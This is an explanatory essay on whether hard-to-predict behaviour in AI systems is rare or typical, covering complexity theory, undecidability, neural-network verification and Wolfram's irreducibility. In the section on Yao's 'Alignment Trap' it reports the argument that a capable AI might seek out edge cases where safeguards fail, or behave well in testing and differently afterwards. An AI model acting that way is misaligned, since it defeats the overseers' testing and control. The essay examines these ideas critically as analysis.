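# Is hard-to-predict behaviour rare or typical in AI systems?

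## What does it mean for behaviour to be computationally hard to predict?

Most current AI systems are built around a neural network, a very large formula that turns an input, such as text or a camera image, into an output. The formula contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and training changes them until the outputs score well on examples. Some of these systems are agents, which take a series of actions, each depending on the results of earlier ones. Nobody writes down the resulting behaviour in advance, so developers, users and regulators have to forecast it. They may need to forecast whether driving software will cope with fog, whether a chatbot will give out dangerous instructions, or what an agent will do in a week of unattended work.

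For some of these forecasts, no known method takes much less computation than running the system. For others, even running the system isn't enough, because a full answer would take more runs than anyone could carry out. Whether such cases are exceptions or typical of trained networks is partly a question for computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires, and partly one for experiments on real models. Theorists and experimenters both speak of "hard" and "rare" cases, but they often mean different things.

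### The parts of a prediction problem

"Is this system predictable?" has no answer as it stands. A forecaster has to fix five things first:

- the system;
- the input distribution, meaning the probabilities with which the system meets different inputs;
- the precision, which might be the exact output, a yes or no about some property of it, or a frequency to within a percentage point;
- the budget of computation;
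- the access, which might include the weights or only the outputs.

The predictor is the person or program that forecasts under these terms. The answer to a question about behaviour is computationally hard to predict when the predictor could work it out with unlimited computation but not within its computing budget.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formalises much the same idea. It defines unpredictability as Q = min E[S(p̂, v)], where S measures how far the forecast from predictor p̂ was from the actual outcome v, such as whether a car arrived safely. Q is the lowest average score, across the situations the system meets, that any predictor within a budget b can achieve. The definition also includes a horizon, since an outcome may be one step ahead or a thousand.

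The paper's illustration has six driving systems, A to F, all with the same 62.5% average performance. System A does worse as the road gets more winding, so a simple curve with one variable forecasts its failures well. The same is true of System B and fog. Forecasting C or D takes both variables, and for E and F even both are of little use to a simple predictor. Average performance therefore shows little about where a system fails.

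### Missing facts, chance and cost

In that definition, the budget b covers data and memory as well as computing time. Combining them is convenient for the mathematics, but it hides the fact that a forecast can fail for three separate reasons.

The predictor may lack information. Someone who knows how winding the road is but has no fog reading will forecast system C badly. To forecast it better, they need a fog reading rather than a faster computer.

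The output may be random. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecast is "70% heads", and its expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, which no amount of computing power can reduce. Chatbots usually draw each word at random from a list of computed probabilities, so their exact wording is also partly random, but the probabilities themselves can still be predicted.

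Behaviour can also be hard to predict because the prediction takes too much computation. A clear example from cryptography is the pseudorandom generator, a deterministic program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a long one that no feasible test can tell from coin flips. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that this is equivalent to saying that no feasible predictor, having seen the string so far, can guess the next bit noticeably better than chance. Suppose the seed has 256 bits and the output a million. A predictor with unlimited computation could look at the first thousand bits, try all 2^256 seeds, keep the one that fits and compute the rest without error. This works because the first thousand bits almost certainly match only one seed, and the seed determines the whole output. The only obstacle is the search. Finzi and colleagues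 prove that the output contains very nearly a million bits of unpredictability for a predictor limited to feasible computation, but only 256 by the classical measure, which ignores how much computation the prediction takes.

Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. The belief that they do rests on the conjecture that some functions are quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Even if they exist, their output is hard to predict only for someone without the seed. Anyone who has the seed can simply run the program, so the same system can be infeasible or trivial to predict depending on what the predictor has access to.

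### One network, several questions

A predictor that has a network's weights, its input and any random numbers it draws can find the output by running the network once. Finzi and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a run takes about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or a fragment of one). A model with 10 billion weights reading 1,000 tokens therefore needs about 20 trillion operations, which a current AI chip can do in a fraction of a second. This is hard only for a predictor that can do less computation than the system, or that needs the answer sooner. Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no way of predicting it takes substantially less computation than running it step by step.

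Other questions about the same network require far more computation to answer. A small network with a 100-bit input and a yes-or-no output has 2^100 possible inputs, or about 1.3 × 10^30. A machine that checked a billion of them every second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all.

If we only want to know how often the network outputs yes, we can run it on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from the input distribution and count the yeses. If the true frequency is p and the sample size is n, the typical error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n), which for n = 10,000 is never more than half a percentage point. The estimate is within about one percentage point of p 95% of the time. The error doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs, so 10,000 runs would also be enough for inputs of 100,000 bits. The method also works without access to the network's weights.

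Sampling has two weaknesses. Precision is expensive: cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many runs, so a million for a tenth of a point. And an output that occurs on one input in a billion has about one chance in 100,000 of turning up at all in 10,000 draws. The estimate of zero will be accurate to well within a point, and if the output is a catastrophic one, that accuracy is worth little. (How far clean test results can bound such rare failures is a statistical subject of its own.)

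Verification goes beyond sampling: it means determining whether *any* input produces a certain output. For neural networks this problem is NP-complete, which roughly means that every known method takes exponential time on some instances. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, point out that a yes-or-no answer conveys little. Their toy network takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and should never give a negative output. On a grid with steps of 0.01, its output is negative at 8,951 of 10,201 points, a violation rate of 87.7%. A verifier would also return "unsafe" for a network with a single bad point.

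Marzari and colleagues' exact counting method splits the input space in half, uses a verifier to check whether each half contains both good and bad points, and keeps splitting until every piece contains only one kind. The method becomes unusable on moderately large networks. This is expected, because they also prove that exact counting is as hard as counting all the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. They therefore turn to a randomised procedure that gives a lower bound on the violation rate with a stated level of confidence. Sampling can still estimate the violation rate to the nearest percentage point with little compute, because the hardness result applies only to exact counts.

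Hardness does not simply rise with the complexity of the system. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, single-layer networks and deeper networks on the same questions. One question is whether changing at most k of the input bits can flip the output. There is a fast method for answering this for trees and single-layer networks, but the problem is NP-complete for deeper networks. Another question is how many ways of filling in the remaining input bits produce a yes when some are fixed. There is a fast method for trees, but the problem is already as hard for single-layer networks as for deeper ones.

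Long runs in an environment also increase the computation needed for prediction. Each action of an agent changes what it sees next, so a predictor must account for the agent together with the websites, files and people it deals with. If the predictor can simulate all of that, predicting a run of a thousand steps takes about a thousand evaluations, done in order, plus the simulation. If it can't, part of the difficulty is missing information rather than computation. For idealised programs with no limit on time or memory, some questions about eventual behaviour are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Less exact questions may still be manageable. Finzi and colleagues give the example of chaotic systems, where a predictor with limited computing power can't calculate the exact state far ahead but can learn the long-run distribution of states.

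### Worst, average and generic cases

Complexity theorists use polynomial time as a proxy for "feasible". A method runs in polynomial time if its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. Work that grows as n² quadruples when n doubles, whereas work that grows as 2^n doubles each time n increases by one. *Computational foundations of the human world* (Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) defines NP as the class of problems whose solutions can be verified in polynomial time but not necessarily found as quickly. Network verification fits this definition because anyone given a supposedly bad input can confirm it by running the network once. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most theorists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time method (the conjecture P ≠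 NP), but nobody has proved it.

All of this concerns worst-case hardness, meaning that every efficient method fails on at least some instances. In network verification, an instance is a network plus a property to check. The proof of hardness, as Marzari and colleagues describe it, matches the solutions of a logical formula one for one with the network inputs that violate the property. It shows that some networks are as hard to verify as the hardest formulas are to solve, but not that training produces such networks. Because the theorem is about how difficulty grows as instances get larger, it also doesn't determine how much computation verifying any particular network takes.

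An algorithm can take far longer in the worst case than it usually does. Gilman, Miasnikov and colleagues (2007), in *Report on Generic Case Complexity*, give the example of the simplex algorithm, which businesses use every day to allocate resources under constraints. It almost always finishes quickly in practice, although mathematicians have constructed inputs on which it takes exponential time.

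An NP-hard problem can be easy on nearly all of its instances. For example, take any NP-hard problem and require each instance to be padded with filler, so that a 100-bit instance becomes a string of about 10,000 bits. Nearly every string of that length lacks the correct padding and can be answered "no" immediately. About 2^100 strings still contain an instance of the original problem, but they are a tiny fraction of the 2^10,000 strings of that length. There is still a limit to how rare hard instances can be. *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) collects results showing that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method for an NP-hard problem can be wrong on only polynomially many instances of each size.

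Average-case analysis therefore attaches a probability distribution to the problem. A problem is hard on average if every efficient method fails on a substantial share of instances drawn from that distribution. *Average-Case Complexity* (Bogdanov and Trevisan, 2008) shows that "efficient on average" needs a careful definition. Suppose a program takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, where it takes 2^n. Its mean running time is about n². On a machine where every run takes the square of its former time, normally a harmless change, the mean jumps to about 2^n because of that one input. The median is also a poor measure, because a program can have a low median running time and still be hopelessly slow on 30% of inputs. Leonid Levin's definition avoids both problems by requiring slower inputs to be correspondingly rarer. The probability of needing more than T steps must be at most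 a polynomial in n divided by some fixed power of T.

Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, since a code that is hard to break only for a few keys would leave most users unprotected. It is unknown whether worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. Bogdanov and Trevisan called this a major open question in 2008. Goldberg, Hu and colleagues (2026) still treat it as a central one in *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity*. They prove that, for a class of problems that includes NP, closing the gap is equivalent to a question about estimating the length of the shortest fast program that prints a given string. They also prove that any efficient reduction that closes the gap must go beyond one standard family of proof techniques. So even if a question about networks is proved NP-hard, nobody can currently infer from that alone that its typical instances are hard.

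Generic-case analysis sets a looser standard than Levin's. A method succeeds if it answers correctly and quickly on a share of inputs that approaches 100% as the inputs get larger, and it need not answer the rest. According to *Generic case completeness* (2016), some problems are provably hard on average yet easy on most inputs. For example, suppose a method takes 2^n steps on 1/n of the inputs of size n, and n² steps on the others. The slow share shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the method meets the generic standard, but the share shrinks far too slowly to meet Levin's.

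### Rare or typical, under which distribution?

3-SAT, the field's standard test problem, shows how much depends on the choice of distribution. The problem is to decide whether a list of clauses, each joining three true-or-false variables (or their negations) with "or", has an assignment that makes every clause true. Gilman and colleagues prove it generically easy with a very simple method, which looks for the eight clauses that cover every combination of signs on the first three variables. Those eight clauses cannot all be true at once, so a formula containing them has no satisfying assignment, and under the paper's way of counting formulas, nearly all long ones contain all eight.

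The opposite result holds for random formulas in which the number of clauses is a fixed multiple of the number of variables. Hemaspaandra and Williams report that modern solvers need exponential time on these formulas, except when there are few clauses. Yet the same solvers can handle a huge variety of the formulas that engineers produce when they check a chip design. To explain this, Hemaspaandra and Williams hypothesise that such formulas are highly repetitive because people build complicated things out of standard parts.

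Whether 3-SAT is typically easy thus depends on where the formulas come from. *Generic Computability, Turing Reducibility and Asymptotic Density* (2010) lists this sensitivity among the main difficulties of average-case work. Generic-case work has the same problem, and *Musings on generic-case complexity* (2015) acknowledges that real inputs may come from a random process far from uniform. When an AI system is open to the public, some people look for inputs that break it, and such inputs may be a large share of what those people send even if they are a small share of ordinary use.

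When the subject is AI, it can also be unclear whether the distribution ranges over inputs to one fixed system or over systems. The halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops, is the standard example of an undecidable problem, yet Gilman and colleagues describe a fast method that solves it for almost all programs on one simple type of machine. The machine's memory is a tape with a left end, and half of all programs step off that end on their first move and crash. The others move left and right much like a random walk, and as the number of available instructions grows, almost all of them also fall off before they repeat an instruction. The method runs a program until it stops, crashes or repeats an instruction, and gives an answer in the first two cases. This theorem is about a distribution over systems, and the typical program in that distribution crashes. Gilman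 and colleagues did not know whether the result holds for a tape that is endless in both directions.

A predictor that fails on 1% of all pairs of a network and an input might fail on 1% of inputs for every network, or it might succeed on every input for 99 networks in 100 and fail on every input for the remaining one. A company about to release a particular network would want to know which is the case. The relevant distribution over systems depends on the architectures, data and training methods that developers choose. It is not uniform over programs or weights, and no one can write it down as a formula.

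## Do impossibility theorems show that unpredictability is normal?

The best-known proofs that prediction has limits show that, for certain questions about computer programs, no method works for every program. They concern programs in general, with no cap on running time or memory, and don't involve a distribution. Several writers have used them to argue that advanced AI must be unpredictable.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

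Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program H, given the text of any program and an input, always finishes and answers correctly. We can then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program p and uses H to check whether p would stop if given its own text as input. D loops forever if H answers that p would stop, and stops if H answers that p would run forever.

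D can be run on its own text. If D stops, H must have returned "it runs forever", which is wrong. If D runs forever, H must have returned "it stops", which is also wrong. So H can't exist.

This barrier is stronger than computational hardness, because unlimited computing time wouldn't help. It also doesn't come from missing facts or chance, since H has the full text of D and D uses no random numbers.

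In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if some programs have a property of behaviour and others lack it, no method can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. Rice's theorem applies only to properties of what a program computes, so it doesn't cover whether the program's text is longer than a page, which anyone can check.

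Neither theorem shows how often a method must fail. Turing's proof constructs one program on which a given H fails, and adding useless lines to it produces infinitely many more. H could still be right about every program that anyone has had a reason to write.

### Two arguments about superintelligence

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as our inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of an intelligent system, even if we know its final goals. Yampolskiy's proof is by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, a system smarter than any human. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. This contradicts the definition of superintelligence, so nobody can make such predictions. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem and Wolfram's irreducibility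 as related results, but his proof doesn't use them.

At most, the proof rules out predicting every decision. Someone who foresees 95% of the system's decisions but misses the cleverest 5% is still less intelligent than the system, so the proof allows for such a person. It also assumes that the predictor has no tools. Anyone with a copy of the system, its inputs and a big enough computer can run it to find out what it will decide, without any special intelligence. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical prediction can still do better than chance. He proposes as a rule of thumb that surprise grows with the gap in intelligence between predictor and system, but he gives no measurements to support it.

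In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy says openly that he is studying the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method for controlling it would also work on easier systems. He leaves average cases to future work and notes that a simple noughts-and-crosses program is fully verifiable. Although a method for the hardest case would carry over to easier systems, a proof that no such method exists would not show that easier systems are uncontrollable.

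Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply Turing's theorem directly. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm people. For any program T, we can write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, and therefore cannot exist. To extend this result to AI, they assume that a superintelligence must be able to simulate any program and that at least one of the operations available to it is harmful. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the "containment problem" of blocking the system when it would do harm and letting it run otherwise.

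Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Its main objection is that Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, while engineers need to know about particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is perfectly predictable. CSER compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also disputes the assumption that a superintelligent AI can simulate any program, since designers could build one that doesn't execute arbitrary subroutines.

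CSER adds that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. That fits most engineers' experience of writing programs by hand, but it may not apply to neural networks, because nobody writes their weights. CSER grants that AI systems may still be unpredictable in practice because they are so complex.

The definition of containment matters too. If "harm" is precisely defined, a controller that blocks everything it can't prove harmless would never let harm through. Such a controller is consistent with Turing's theorem, which implies only that it must also block some harmless behaviour. The theorem doesn't determine whether this would be a small part of what the system does or nearly all of it.

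Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar concession. Their result means that no single algorithm handles every instance, and they write that approximate methods would in the best case leave an arbitrarily small but positive error rate. This passage is missing from the preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016). In both versions, they note that people use smartphones every day without proof that an app won't start a nuclear war. The authors doubt that the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory can't settle this.

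### Why a network of fixed size is different

A question can be undecidable in general and still have an answer for every given size. Alfonseca and colleagues use the example of the busy beaver, which is the program of a given size, on a simple idealised machine, that writes the most symbols before it stops. No single algorithm can identify the busy beavers of every size. A method exists for each size, but the methods must get more complex without limit as the size grows. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues described the five-state case as open, with about 40 programs that nobody had proved to run forever. An online collaboration settled it in 2024. With six states, one program discovered in 2010 stops only after more than 10^36,534 steps, so a decidable question can still be far from feasible to answer.

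An ordinary neural network applies a fixed series of layers to its input and always finishes. A chatbot does this once for each token, up to a limit. An agent limited to a thousand steps on a finite computer also has to finish, so running a full copy of it and its environment would show whether it does harm. Today's coding agents routinely write and run new programs, so they don't fit well with CSER's idea of an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines. But a time limit on each program is enough to keep the question of whether the agent does harm decidable.

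Any question about all inputs remains difficult, because there are far too many to try one by one. The relevant theorem here is about NP-completeness, rather than Turing's. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verification is NP-complete for networks made of ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative numbers into zero.

Each ReLU unit is therefore either on or off. Once the on-off pattern of all the units is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a standard fast method can check whether any input with that pattern violates the property. But a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 patterns, or about 2 × 10^90, which is too many to check one by one.

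A verifier might avoid going through the patterns, but the hardness proof makes it very unlikely that any shortcut works for every network. The proof turns 3-SAT formulas into networks. In one version, each true-or-false variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes one ReLU unit. For the clause "a or b or not c", the unit computes max(0, c − a − b). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these units' outputs, so it reaches 1 only when every clause is true.

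The second output is used to rule out fractional values. It sums x − 2·max(0, x − 0.5) over all variables x, and this term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a satisfying assignment exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. A verifier that was fast on all networks would also solve every 3-SAT problem quickly.

### What verifiers can handle

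Developers of verification tools compare them in a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. In each test, a tool has to prove that a network has some property for every input in a given region, or else find an input that breaks it. A typical property is that no tiny change to the pixels of a certain photograph changes the label. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, ranked seven tools on 16 main sets of tests and 9 additional ones. These four sets give an idea of the scale:

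| What the network does | Adjustable numbers | Inputs | Time limit per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft on avoiding collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds |
| Classifies sentences sent to a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds |
| Labels images (small transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| Labels images (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 of the main tests, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. It first calculates limits on how high or low each unit's value can go within the region. If a unit is always on or always off there, the tool can skip the other case. It then splits the problem in two only where the limits are too loose, and repeats. A network with 300 units, like those in the aircraft tests, may therefore need far fewer than 2^300 cases, the number of possible on-off patterns. When researchers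 first posed those aircraft problems, verifying one took anywhere from seconds to days, and some runs never finished.

These counts don't show how often real networks are easy to verify, because the people who proposed the tests often removed the easy ones. For the small transformers, they discarded any test that a basic method could prove or a standard attack could break. The main scores don't show this either, because the organisers calculated them relative to the best tool on each set rather than to the number of tests.

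How hard a network is to verify depends on how it is built as well as on what it computes. A program called Relusplitter produced one set of tests by rewriting networks so that they give exactly the same outputs but are harder to verify. It replaces units that would stay on or off throughout a region of inputs with ones that switch.

The largest network in the competition has 138 million adjustable numbers and recognises images. None of the networks is a large language model. The transformers have only two or three layers because transformers are so difficult to verify, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. In the chatbot tests, a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The tools verify only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input, so the proof doesn't cover the language model.

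One entrant, SobolBox, relies on sampling. It tries many inputs spread across the region, searches near the most extreme results, and reports a network as safe if it finds no violation. Under the strictest scoring, it gave 55 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. When Kaulen and colleagues also accepted counterexamples that came within a millionth of breaking the property, the number rose to 437, because sampling had missed hundreds of these near-violations. α,β-CROWN made no such errors under either scoring.

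### From some instances to most

Even for the halting problem, the fact that some instances are hard doesn't mean that most are. In 2006, Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved that a fast method can decide halting for almost all programs on machines whose tape has a left end, because almost all of these programs run off that end.

The share of failures shrinks slowly as the number of states grows. A program with n internal states usually takes somewhat more than √n steps before a state repeats, and a random walk that starts at the left end of the tape rarely stays on it that long. About 8% of programs stay on the tape that long when n is 10,000, and under 3% when n is a million.

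A program can't fall off a tape that has no ends, but some programs are still easy to predict. If the next state in each of a program's 2n instructions is chosen at random from the n ordinary states and the "stop" state, the chance that no instruction leads to "stop" is (n/(n+1))^(2n). This approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%, as n grows. These programs run forever because they have no way to stop. The other 86.5% have no equally simple test.

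The result is different again in a programming language where the computer ignores everything after the word "end". Any short program can then be padded by adding "end" and any further text. If all texts of a given length are equally likely, the padded versions of a particular program make up the same tiny share at every greater length. Now suppose that a method for deciding whether programs halt never gave a wrong answer, and that the share of texts it couldn't answer fell towards zero as texts got longer. It could then answer for at least one padded version of every short program, so trying all the padded versions would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Any method that makes no mistakes must therefore leave unanswered a share of programs that doesn't shrink to zero. Turing's theorem applies to all three cases, but how common hard programs are depends on how the machine works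 and how one counts.

Random 3-SAT shows the same thing within a single problem. Suppose a formula has n variables and m random clauses. Each clause rules out one in eight of the 2^n possible assignments, so on average 2^n × (7/8)^m assignments satisfy the formula. That average drops below one at about 5.2 clauses per variable, so well above this ratio almost no formula has a solution. In experiments since the 1990s, formulas switch from mostly solvable to mostly unsolvable at about 4.27 clauses per variable, and solvers take longest near that point. With far fewer clauses, a solver soon finds one of the many solutions, and with far more, it soon reaches contradictions. Near 4.27, it often has to search for a long time before it can rule out a promising partial assignment.

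VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas, with up to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable. Edoardo Manino designed them as tests with known answers that would expose bugs in verification tools. He built the networks from formulas rather than training them, so they aren't evidence of how often trained networks contain problems from the hard region.

### A disputed proof about learning

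The same gap appears in an argument about whether machines can learn to behave like people. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed in 2024 to have proved that creating human-like AI by learning from data is computationally intractable. They imagined an engineer who can draw as many examples as needed of how people behave in various situations. The engineer must find a program of limited length that matches human behaviour noticeably better than guessing. They argued that a fast method for this would also solve a problem already known to be intractable. That problem is to decide, from examples with yes-or-no labels, whether some short, fast program predicts the labels perfectly or no short program does much better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

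*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the error is in how the proof treats the distribution of the data. The informal argument is about situations and human behaviour, but the formal proof requires a method that can learn from any distribution a fast program can generate. That includes distributions in which a cryptographic scrambling function produces the behaviour, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that. For example, if the data include people's chess moves, those moves follow the rules of chess, which already excludes most conceivable distributions.

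Guerzhoy points out that one could replace "human behaviour" in the proof with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, without changing the mathematics. The proof would then show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it since 2012. It would also show that learning the trivial task of telling dark images from bright ones is intractable.

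He compares the mistake to calling a particular logical formula hard to solve because the general problem is NP-complete. The formula might have only two variables per clause, and fast methods solve all formulas of that kind. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is learnable. A valid proof in either direction would need a mathematical description of human behaviour, and would have to account for the fact that some types of network learn some types of data far more easily than others.

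### When the system looks for the worst case

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that average-case behaviour offers little reassurance when a system is highly capable. His preprint includes a theorem that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete, the counterpart of NP-completeness for questions where a single counterexample proves the answer is "no". To prove hardness, he turns a logical formula into a system that is safe only if the formula is true under every assignment. He anticipates the objection that this is a worst-case result, and replies that a capable AI is a powerful optimiser that will search for the edge cases where safeguards fail if its objective conflicts with ours. It may also behave well during testing and differently afterwards, or change its surroundings until they no longer resemble the test conditions. He adds that the average hardly matters when one failure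 could be catastrophic.

This argument is partly right. If something is searching for failures, the system will face a different distribution of inputs and situations than in ordinary use, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use may be far too low. But Yao assumes the conflict of objectives rather than proving it. He also assumes that a system is safe only if no possible input leads to catastrophe, so it is unsurprising that worst cases decide the outcome.

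His reply also conflates two meanings of "worst case". An optimiser with bad aims looks for the situation with the worst outcome, while a hardness theorem is about the instances that take the most computation to solve, and these needn't be the same. The 1,082 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found were all bad cases, and it found each within a time limit. If a failure is infeasible to find, the AI faces the same obstacle as the people checking it, unless it has more computing power or information than they do. Knowledge of a deliberately planted hidden trigger would be such information. Yao uses a trigger of this kind in another theorem, but he doesn't show that ordinary training would produce one.

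Yao says his results also hold when society tolerates a small error rate, but his theorem for this covers only tolerances below the smallest possible non-zero error rate. If inputs are 100 bits long and equally likely, that rate is one in 2^100, or about 8 × 10^−31. He estimates that in general the hardness persists below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as systems become more expressive, and then claims that a tolerance of one in a billion lies below it for any sufficiently complex system. This is backwards, because as the threshold shrinks, one in a billion ends up above it, where his theorem no longer applies. About three billion random test runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, as long as the runs resembled real use. That is a lot of testing, and it doesn't help against an adversary who chooses the inputs, but the amount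 needed doesn't grow exponentially with the size of the system.

His evidence that safe systems are rare comes from treating AI systems as random draws from all possible systems, but developers select systems by training them. In one calculation, he generated 50,000 simple linear systems at random and found that 0.372% had a hazard probability below 1%. In another, he counted all the possible yes-or-no functions on m inputs and supposed that exactly one was safe.

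## Does most computation have no shortcut, as Wolfram argues?

Theorems about all programs don't show how often prediction fails on the programs people encounter. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist who runs the software company Wolfram Research, has studied this question by experiment. Since 1981 he has listed large numbers of very simple programs, run them and looked at what they do. He concludes that almost any program whose behaviour isn't obviously simple has no shortcut, and he extends this to trained neural networks. If he is right, hard-to-predict behaviour is normal in any system that does much computing.

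### Rule 30 by hand

Wolfram's main test case is the elementary cellular automaton. It is a row of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, which all change together at each step. A cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so a rule is a list of eight outputs, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Each rule's number is its list of outputs read in binary. For rule 30 the list is 00011110:

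| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Starting from a single 1, the first rows are:

```
row 0   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
row 1   0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
row 2   0 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 0
row 3   0 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0
row 4   1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

In row 1, the cell to the left of the original 1 has 001 above it, so it becomes 1. The original cell has 010 above it and stays 1, and the cell to its right has 100 above it and becomes 1. In row 2, the middle cell has 111 above it, so it becomes 0. The process has no randomness, but the middle column (1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on) looks like a series of coin flips. In 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for settling whether finding the nth value in that column must take at least about n steps.

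Rule 254 is much easier to predict. A cell becomes 1 unless all three cells above it are 0, so a single 1 grows into a solid block that gains one cell on each side at every step. A cell d places from the centre is 1 at step t exactly when d is no more than t, so anyone can work out the millionth row without running the rule.

Wolfram sorts automata into four classes. Class 1 automata settle into a uniform state, and class 2 automata settle into repeating or nested patterns. Class 3 rules, such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random. Class 4 rules, such as rule 110, produce small structures that move and collide. He hypothesises that most rules in classes 3 and 4 are computationally irreducible.

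However, a rule can produce random-looking behaviour and still have a shortcut. Under rule 90, a cell becomes 1 when exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. From a random starting row the result looks random, and rule 90 usually counts as class 3. But two steps have the same effect as one step that uses the cells two places away, four steps have the same effect as one that uses the cells four places away, and so on for each power of two. A million is the sum of seven powers of two, so seven passes over the row give the same result as a million steps.

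Complex rules are also a minority among the 256. If mirror images and versions with 0 and 1 swapped count as the same rule, 88 rules remain. A common classification puts 15 of them in classes 3 and 4, and four of those 15 have shortcuts like rule 90's. Complex behaviour becomes more common in automata with longer and less regular rule tables, so what counts as "typical" depends on the set of rules considered.

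### What mathematicians have proved

In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram derives irreducibility from his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the claim that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple carry out equally sophisticated computations. A predictor, whether a person or an AI, is also a computational process. It can't be more sophisticated than the system it studies, so it can't systematically reach the result in fewer steps.

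The principle is a conjecture. The best-supported case is rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved to be universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation an ordinary computer can. Some questions about rule 110's eventual behaviour are therefore undecidable.

Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved in 2006 that predicting rule 110 a given number of steps ahead is P-complete. The problem is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, because finding one cell after t steps takes at most about t² cell updates. P-complete problems are the problems in P that seem hardest to speed up with parallel processing. If a machine with polynomially many processors could predict rule 110 in time that grew only as a power of log t, every problem in P would allow a similar speed-up. Most theorists think such a speed-up for all of P is impossible, but nobody has proved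 it.

P-completeness doesn't rule out a method that takes, say, t^1.5 operations instead of t². Both results also depend on carefully built starting rows, so they don't show how hard rule 110 is to predict from an ordinary row. No one has proved that rule 30 is universal.

Some computations have no large shortcut. Theorists have proved, for example, that some problems can be solved in about n³ steps, but that no method can solve every instance of them in n² steps. No one has proved Wolfram's claim that such computations are nearly everywhere.

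The argument from equivalence to irreducibility also has a gap, because a universal system can carry out any computation but may not do so efficiently. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) gives the example of a colony in which every bacterium splits in two each generation. Starting from one bacterium, a program that adds the new ones individually needs over a billion additions to reach generation 30. A program that doubles the total each time needs 30 steps, and one that uses repeated squaring needs even fewer. A universal computer can run the slow program even though faster ones exist, so universality doesn't rule out a shortcut.

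### From automata to neural networks

Wolfram considers both whether AI can predict other systems and whether AI itself can be predicted. In one experiment, he trained a network with about 800,000 weights to continue the patterns of a cellular automaton, using 32 million examples, each 64 cells wide. The network predicted the simple parts correctly but got the complicated parts only roughly right. He expected this result, but one network's failure can't show that no shortcut exists.

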